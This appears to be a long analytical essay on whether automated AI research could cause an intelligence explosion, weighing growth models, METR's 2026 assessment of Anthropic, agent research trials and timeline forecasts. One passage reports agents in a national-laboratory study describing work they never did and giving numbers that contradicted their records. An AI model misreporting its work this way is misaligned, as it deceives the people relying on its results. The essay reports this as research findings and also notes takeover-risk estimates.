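Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the remaining ones are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 because companies spent far more on research, which made up for an 18-fold fall in the industry's research productivity.

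AI researchers would face the same diminishing returns because, as Thorstad says, the difficulty lies in the problems themselves. But the growth equation already includes this difficulty as β. Chip companies overcame it by adding researchers, and an AI system that improves its own efficiency also adds researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue from past data that this growth in researchers could outweigh the diminishing returns.

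Thorstad answers that even a small decline in productivity becomes large over many rounds of self-improvement. That is true, but the gains from a larger AI workforce also build up over those rounds. In the standard model, whichever effect is stronger at the start stays stronger. Once an explosion has begun, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would stop it only if that difficulty rose at an increasing rate or the technology approached some limit.

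AI research could speed itself up that much, but its gains could also shrink too quickly. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) describes a system that improves itself forever, but each gain is half the last. If it starts at 100 and gains 50, then 25, then 12.5, it never passes 200. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of its own development much more than others, which could produce short "growth spurts". For instance, if the low-level code that runs a model is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether the growing difficulty of finding new ideas has already begun to slow AI research, or whether automation will first speed it up dramatically.

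Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Chess programs have used exponentially more compute, while their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen only linearly. Ord's analysis weakens this objection. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise means that the odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Progress can look fast or slow depending on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence.

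Thorstad mainly argues against the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A claim that strong needs much better evidence than anyone has produced. But Thorstad accepts that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas may not seriously slow research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A few years of progress beyond human researchers might be such a jump, and might also be enough to close the critical window.

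### Training time

A new model may take months to train. If research became ten times as fast while training did not, finished ideas would pile up until the next training run.

In the online summary of *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have repeatedly made training more efficient, and that a company could use some of those gains to finish training sooner instead of building a stronger model. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) tested this by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled, so the company had to use one doubling of software efficiency on faster training each time. This requirement hardly changed their results.

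This answers the objection only while training time can keep falling, and Ord's minimum generation time could limit how far it falls. If a major training run always took at least three months, a society with a year to respond would face about four new models, each perhaps much stronger than the last. Companies would also keep improving models between major runs.

### How many years could fit into one?

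Davidson and Houlden have made the most direct estimate of how much progress an intelligence explosion would compress into a short time. They work at Forethought, the research organisation that published *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They start from the moment when a company has replaced each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. They assume that compute then stops growing and that nobody pauses to check whether the work is safe.

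The extra labour speeds up research by much less than 900 times, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share compute for experiments. A simple economic model gives a speed-up of about 15 times, and surveys of researchers suggest roughly 10 to 28. Davidson and Houlden choose a cautious range of 2 to 32 times faster software progress, with a median of 8.

Progress then accelerates if the ratio λα/β is above 1, where α is the weight of labour in research compared with compute. They also call this ratio r, although it differs from the r in the growth equation, which has the same threshold. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give a ratio of 1.2. At those values, each doubling of software takes only about 3% less time than the last, so most of the compression comes from the initial jump in speed. Progress slows again as software nears its limits.

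The evidence for the ratio is thin. Davidson and Houlden started with an estimate of 1.4 from computer vision. They raised it to about 4 because better training also makes models more capable and developers improve models after training. They then lowered it to 1.2, mainly to allow for fixed hardware and for returns that worsen over time. Each step is reasonable, but the adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and the threshold.

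They ran many simulations with values drawn from their ranges, and counted progress in years at the recent overall pace.

| Progress compressed | Into a year or less | Into four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

About three years passed between GPT-2, whose writing was barely coherent, and ChatGPT. If another three years' worth of progress after full automation were enough to close the critical window, then by these odds the window would more likely than not close within a year of automation. If it took ten years' worth, people would probably have more than a year. The estimates don't cover when automation will happen.

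The largest uncertainty is how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden allow for gains from a million-fold to ten-quadrillion-fold, based partly on guesses about how much more efficiently a machine could learn than a human brain. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson agreed that the range should be much wider, which would make very dramatic explosions more likely. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion would improve algorithms by much more than tenfold, which is only about a year's progress at the recent pace.

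Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. In their model, it would be strong enough only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the average gain per point since early 2025 has been about 9%, even using a report from Anthropic's engineers that is probably exaggerated, but they think the figure has been rising. This is some evidence that a self-sustaining explosion had not begun by the time of their estimate, but much weaker evidence that one is far away.

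### Explosions that are narrower or slower

An explosion might at first affect only work that computers can check quickly. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could advance quickly in software and mathematics while progress remained slow in messier fields. The window for decisions might then be very short for cyberattacks and longer for weapons that someone has to build and test.

However, laboratories would not necessarily hold other fields back for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a formula for research in general that gives intellectual work a weight of about 0.7 and physical work and equipment the remaining 0.3. Under that formula, 1,000 times as much intellectual work in the same laboratories would multiply research effort by about 126, before allowing for duplication. This assumes that thinking can partly replace experiments, which is as uncertain in chemistry as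 in AI.

AI progress could keep accelerating even if the software loop stalls. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two other feedback loops. In one, AI improves chip technology as well as software. In the other, it also automates the whole process of making chips. Both would probably start more gradually than a software explosion, because factories take time to build, but could eventually become very fast. An explosion involving the whole chip industry would be spread across many companies and countries, so more people would have the time and power to influence it.

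## What do the measurements of 2026 show?

Whether AI research can speed itself up depends on quantities that people outside AI companies have rarely been able to measure. In November 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, published the most direct measurement so far. Its staff spent eleven weeks studying internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. They think most of the increase comes from AI.

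At double the pace, two years of progress take one year. That is a large change, but it is far slower than making years of progress in months, and it does not show whether the pace will keep rising.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast,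 Mostly Redacted* (2026).

The main public evidence is a set of scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024. The last column of the table below converts each of METR's estimates into months of progress at the earlier pace.

| Analysis | Pace compared with before | Earlier progress that fits into a year |
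|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 months |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 months |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 months |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times | 17 months |

The confidence interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa notes, it allows only for error in each model's score. The estimate also depends on METR's assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index alone therefore can't show whether the pace increased slightly or nearly tripled.

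METR suggests two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do. The first would mean the true acceleration is smaller, while the second gives less reason to think so.

A lasting change in pace looks more likely when unreleased models are included. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which puts models the public never saw on the same timeline as the others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Claude Mythos appeared, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the internal models raises an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9.

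METR based its overall judgement, "around twice", on more than the index. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, and its team did not fully agree. The estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, meaning those whose results a computer can grade. Progress on messier work may have been slower.

Readers can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that nothing obvious would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding matters a great deal for the length of the window, but it is among the hardest for outsiders to assess. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged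 that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but said that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That is plausible, though Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy.

METR kept control of its conclusions and disclosed several awkward facts about the process. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Midway through the process, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR also admitted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

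Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe but considered it plausible that they had already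 crossed an early warning threshold. Estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9, so nobody can say with much confidence whether the company is above or below 2.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. At double the previous pace, AI would account for about four-fifths of the extra year of progress made each calendar year. METR says this guess is substantially uncertain, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

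METR is less sure what caused the acceleration, but it "confidently" ruled out faster growth in training compute, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much AI contributed. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more.

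Getting from here to an intelligence explosion takes several further steps. In September 2026 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, set out the route from delegated tasks to an intelligence explosion as a chain. Dividing it into five claims makes it easier to test:

1. AI can do many of the tasks that researchers delegate to it.
2. Delegating these tasks makes the researchers much more productive overall.
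3. More productive researchers improve AI faster.
4. AI becomes able to carry out whole research projects, including the decisions about what to try and when to give up.
5. Progress then keeps getting faster, even without more people or more computing power.

METR's assessment is mainly evidence for the third claim. Each of the others needs evidence of its own.

### From delegated tasks to more productive researchers

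AI companies have published a good deal about the tasks they delegate to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot until 2025, and that agents (models that carry out multi-step work on their own) now write and edit whole files. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its software, according to gentic.news. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes more than 800 fixes that Anthropic made in April 2026 to the interface other programs use to access its models. Engineers estimated that people would have needed four years to make these fixes without AI.

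These figures are consistent with a lot of human checking. Anthropic used a language model to sort coding problems by difficulty, and in May 2026 its programming agent, Claude Code, could still solve only about 90% of the trivial ones. The company puts the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision at 26%, far below the share of code that AI writes. The Decoder reports another Anthropic measure, on which people make less than 10% of the decisions about direction, but that measure counts every decision equally. Anthropic credits Claude with the incremental work between major changes of approach, so the few decisions left to people may include the most important ones.

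OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart on which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. The chart shows how much researchers rely on AI, but spending could rise faster than results. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that none of the three models in that family, including Sol and Luna, reached the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

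The effect on researchers' productivity is harder to measure. Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues from this that coding agents must have more than doubled the average researcher's output, even though coding is only part of the job. The argument depends on a line of code being as useful as it was before. If agents write longer programs to do the same thing, the true gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

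Controlled experiments have given much lower figures, though with earlier models and different people. METR (2026) found that open-source programmers in early 2025 took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. In a later experiment, some of the same programmers took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), while newly recruited programmers took only 4% less. METR thinks these results could greatly understate the benefit, because the experiment lost the programmers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Experiments that require people to work without AI some of the time become harder to run as AI becomes more useful.

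Asking people has a different weakness, since METR found their estimates of their own speed quite unreliable. In METR's survey of AI use (2026), respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Anthropic staff, voting by emoji in informal Slack polls, said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

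A twelvefold gain for researchers and a twofold gain for the company could both be right. Cotra infers from the company's pace how much help its researchers must be getting. AI models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Growth in training compute did not speed up, so better algorithms had to supply all of the extra progress. If algorithms supplied half of the progress before, they would now have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

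Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, total effort rises only with the square root of labour. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times as much, which she compares to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

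The answer depends heavily on the true acceleration. If it is 1.4, algorithms need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, and the same calculation gives about a threefold gain in labour before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. The staff polls fit the higher figure better, but people in a hurry to try a new tool may misjudge how much it helps.

### Can AI carry out whole projects?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the fourth claim. They gave an AI agent the central question of an unpublished research paper and asked the paper's authors to grade what the agent wrote. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had already spent months on the question.

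They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about how models that work with tables could detect when new data differ from the data they can handle. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on model use, computing power for experiments and full access to the web.

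The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though most of the colleagues Kirgis's team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on endless errors. But the human authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. Both started with ideas much like the human authors' first ideas, then dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. An AI reviewer found many of the faults that the human graders later found, and repeatedly rejected the agents' drafts. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims and did not reconsider their approach.

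Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. Anthropic has also released better models since. The largest doubt is whether the results are relevant to work at leading companies, because Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of that work is open-ended research and how much is raising a known score, which agents already do well.

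Agents have done no better in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for following up their own work, in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. They also listed the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine leading agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, mostly because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind in their two projects. If such cheating is common elsewhere, a company that handed over whole projects would need people to check them, which would use up some of the time saved.

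None of this contradicts METR's finding. At Anthropic, people still choose many of the questions and judge the answers, and AI speeds up the work in between. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life", which imply that such contributions could come soon. On the public evidence, the fourth claim is therefore false for now, but it could quickly become true.

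### Would the pace keep rising?

Some people have taken METR's report as evidence that an intelligence explosion is close. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the conclusion that AI will soon fully automate AI research from the further conclusion that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence.

Davidson considers the report strong evidence for the first, because AI turned out to be better at AI research than Davidson had realised, and to be improving faster. Davidson considers it only moderate evidence for the second, because an explosion needs a feedback loop with three stages, and the report provides stronger evidence for some stages than for others.

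In the first stage, better models supply more research labour. Davidson now thinks this effect is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in the capabilities index came with a large rise in how much models helped researchers.

In the second stage, extra labour has to increase total research effort, even though compute for experiments may be scarce. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than usual. Some economists think extra labour achieves almost nothing unless compute also grows faster, but Davidson thinks the report rules that out. Compute shortages could still become serious later. Compute also kept growing throughout this period, so nobody has yet observed what happens when labour increases sharply and compute stays fixed, which is the case that matters most for an explosion lasting months.

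The third stage is the return on research effort, or how much better the models get for a given amount of work. Davidson raises this estimate a little because some of the recent progress seems to have come from easier improvements, such as those from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should raise it more, since something else must then have made progress easier. This reasoning is sound for the past year, but easy improvements can run out. If researchers are now using up a rich supply of ideas from reinforcement learning, the returns of 2026 would be a poor guide to those of 2027.

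Davidson concludes that the matter "could go either way". Even if progress never accelerates by itself, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster and doubts that society could cope with that.

Cotra's extrapolation is more alarming. As models improve, they will speed up researchers further, who will then improve the models faster still. Cotra finds that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls it naive because it continues the recent trend and assumes that nothing slows progress.

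METR's central figure can't show whether the acceleration is compounding. It compares the average pace before October 2025 with the average pace after it, and a pace that doubled once and then stayed level could give about the same ratio as one that was still rising. Over the next two years, a steady doubled pace would bring as much progress as four years at the old rate, while a pace that doubled again each year would bring as much as twelve.

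Cotra partly answers this. Ideas get harder to find, so researchers need more and more help just to maintain a doubled pace, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at about its old rate. A steady pace would therefore still mean that AI was contributing more each month. But a growing contribution is a weaker effect than a loop that makes progress ever faster, and the mathematics in the previous section showed how much depends on the difference. Ord would add that runaway growth also requires each generation of AI to take much less time to develop than the one before, which an index of capability does not measure.

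### The case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026), a futurist and science fiction writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress far faster than almost any other technology, but he does not expect an intelligence explosion soon. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, and that companies have needed exponentially more resources to keep improving their models at the same rate. As ideas get harder to find, companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

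The size of Naam's gap is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak to sustain itself, but by less than a factor of two. These estimates come from different models, and such a wide disagreement suggests that nobody has measured the loop well. Naam agrees that better data are needed and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

In September 2026, Naam saw no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's report, published six weeks later, is evidence against part of Naam's argument. If Anthropic's progress doubled and AI was the main cause, AI has done more than keep research from slowing down. But the report barely weakens Naam's case if the true acceleration was a factor of 1.1, the bottom of METR's range.

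Several kinds of data would count more heavily against Naam:

- The pace keeps rising through 2027, while compute and staff grow no faster than before.
- Each further point on the capabilities index adds more to research productivity than the last one did, and the gain passes the level at which the loop sustains itself.
- The time between one generation of models and the next keeps shrinking.
- Agents start to pass tests like those of Kirgis and colleagues, on questions with answers they have not seen.

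It would support Naam's view if the pace of progress fell back once the gains from reinforcement learning ran out, or if it stayed level despite much more AI labour. Outsiders can run the tests of agents themselves, but they depend mostly on the companies for the other measurements. Anthropic removed METR's estimates of algorithmic progress from the public report.

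## How well have forecasts of the timing held up?

Few people outside the AI companies can see the data that METR saw, so most people have to rely on forecasters to judge how short the critical window is. The AI Futures Project has the most useful record because, since April 2025, its members have published dates, graded their own predictions and explained most of their revisions. They moved their dates later at first, then earlier three times in 2026, sometimes by more than a year.

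### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that fully automates its programming and reaches superintelligence, both in 2027. It includes many numbers so that others could later check it.

The AI 2027 team considered 2027 the most likely single year for an intelligence explosion, but their median estimates were later. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, still expects the explosion not to happen that year. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the group was working. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, so the team expected actual progress to be slower.

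In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so changes that take six and a half months in the scenario were taking ten. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%. The averaging method mattered as much as the new data. The 65% figure weights each category of prediction equally, and weighting each individual prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% in February too.

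The individual predictions varied in accuracy. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

The worst result was for how much AI was speeding up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo had decided that their starting estimate was too high, so their estimate of the speed-up at the end of 2025 was roughly the one the scenario had started with. The blog Second Thoughts objected that this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted level, and that the 65% came mainly from measures such as benchmark scores and data centres. The objection is serious because an intelligence explosion depends on that speed-up. One reply was that revenue had since overtaken the scenario. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI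 progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue in September 2026 at around $65 billion, against $38 billion for the scenario's leading company. But revenue shows that customers find AI useful, which is weak evidence that it speeds up research.

In the scenario, China's government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026. In August the AI Futures Project counted this as a miss, though the predicted Chinese lag of about six months was close to the seven months the project measured.

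### Later, then earlier

The group's 2026 forecasts mostly concern the Automated Coder, an AI system that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. The 2025 entries in the table are for related milestones, so the first change in each column is only approximate.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) |
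| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In January 2026, newspapers reported the later dates. The Guardian said in a headline that a leading expert had delayed the timeline for AI's "possible destruction of humanity". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project said this coverage contained substantial errors. Within three months, the forecast dates were moving earlier.

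Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) based *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* partly on METR's time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Measurements of new models showed the horizon still growing quickly, and Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, but this was a personal judgement based on how impressive he found Claude Opus 4.6.

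In August 2026 the group added two more methods, one based on revenue and one on how many times faster AI makes programmers. For the simplest version of the second, Kokotajlo guessed that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, and that the speed-up minus 1 was doubling every five months. That figure must then rise from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. Kokotajlo treated a speed-up of 1.04, from a METR experiment, as something like a lower bound. Starting from there, the same calculation requires nearly nine doublings and gives the spring of 2030, so uncertainty about how much AI was already speeding up programmers in August 2026 shifts the forecast by about two years.

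All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. Such agreement justifies more confidence only to the extent that the methods are independent. Kokotajlo chose the inputs to all three and based the doubling time partly on the views of Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. The group admitted that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed what it already believed.

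It also announced that its forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Until then, the forecasters had not settled whether to allow for governments slowing development, and some had assumed the opposite of what their published material implied. So the dates in the table may not all be forecasts of quite the same thing.

### The November forecast

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one. On this measure, the world was now five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

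All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would leave a company no reason to keep its human researchers, will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, better than the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks, will arrive before 2028. As recently as August, Lifland expected the easier Automated Coder milestone in 2030.

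They used six methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit to research of each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
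| Davidson's simple model of a software explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These six pieces of evidence are not independent, because several start from METR's estimate or from what Anthropic's staff say about themselves. Davidson's model assumes that a software explosion will happen and estimates when, so it can't show that one will.

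The last method gives the most dramatic date and deserves the least trust. The full model simulates many possible futures under different settings, and the group discarded every run in which AI was not yet speeding up progress 1.7-fold. The remaining runs would have been at the extreme edge of the model's results three months before. METR's estimate could easily be too high, and a lower threshold would have kept slower futures. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later. They looked for why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They also said that they had published quickly because the matter was urgent, and that they might have made modelling errors, though probably none that would change the main conclusions.

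All of these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows down substantially. That assumption suits someone deciding whether to intervene, but it will make the forecasts hard to grade. If some companies delay some training runs and 2028 begins without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecasters could fairly say that their condition was not met, though critics would have reason to suspect an excuse. The group could avoid that argument by stating now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.

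### Other forecasters

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, reported an equally large change of mind. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

The main reason was mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of open problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. Patel thinks AI research rewards this kind of work even more, because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas an AI company mostly wants a training recipe that works, even if nobody can explain it. This is a good argument where testing an idea takes little computing power, as checking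 a proof does. But a company may need a large training run to find out whether a recipe works, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiments were poor at deciding which ideas deserved further testing.

Christiano gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), Christiano changed his view because of the recent run of mathematical results and METR's finding.

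Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, looked at much the same evidence and kept a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil told Patel that the main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion without more computing power or real data, and gave this only a 10% to 20% chance within three years. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that fold laundry at about human speed, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. It should be much clearer a year from now whose forecast was closer.

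Mowshowitz falls between them, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at not far below 50%. He thinks some people are overreacting to METR, and also that they should have changed their minds months earlier, when the companies were already describing their own acceleration.

### The wider record

Large surveys have given much later dates. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined answer gave even odds by 2047. The 2022 survey had given 2060. When the researchers were asked about full automation of every occupation, the combined answer was 2116. The two outcomes are nearly the same, so the 69-year gap suggests that many of the researchers had no settled view.

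Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd also compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were mostly too slow.

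Forecasters have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes them overestimating progress. For example, they predicted a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the best model reached 81%. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Epoch AI also notes that people can expect AGI to arrive late either because they expect slow progress on benchmarks or because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to AGI. Rapid progress on benchmarks is evidence against the first belief but little evidence against the second, which limits what any of these scores can prove. The forecasts graded so far are mostly about test scores, revenue and similar quantities. Nobody has yet been able to grade a forecast of what happens after AI takes over AI research, the subject on which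 Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree most.

### What a sceptic can still claim

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) describes a "responsible" scepticism that accepts how good AI has become. Williams divides the alarming view into three predictions: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon afterwards. Each prediction covers the direction of change, its speed and its scale.

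A responsible sceptic can doubt the predicted speed and scale of AI-driven change, though Williams thinks the best sceptical arguments don't cast doubt on its direction. Self-improvement may be slower than predicted, superintelligence patchier and the transformation more gradual. More generally, changes this large and fast almost never happen, so predicting one in the next few years should require very strong evidence. But Williams knows of no decisive argument against the alarming view, and therefore thinks sceptics must accept that it may be right and give that possibility heavy weight in public decisions.

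This is a fair account of where the evidence leaves scepticism, but agreement about direction does not settle the timing. It is consistent with superintelligence arriving in 2050 or as early as 2028, and only the earlier date would leave legislatures too little time. The agreement does rule out treating AI as a passing fashion that nobody needs to prepare for.

### How far to trust the dates

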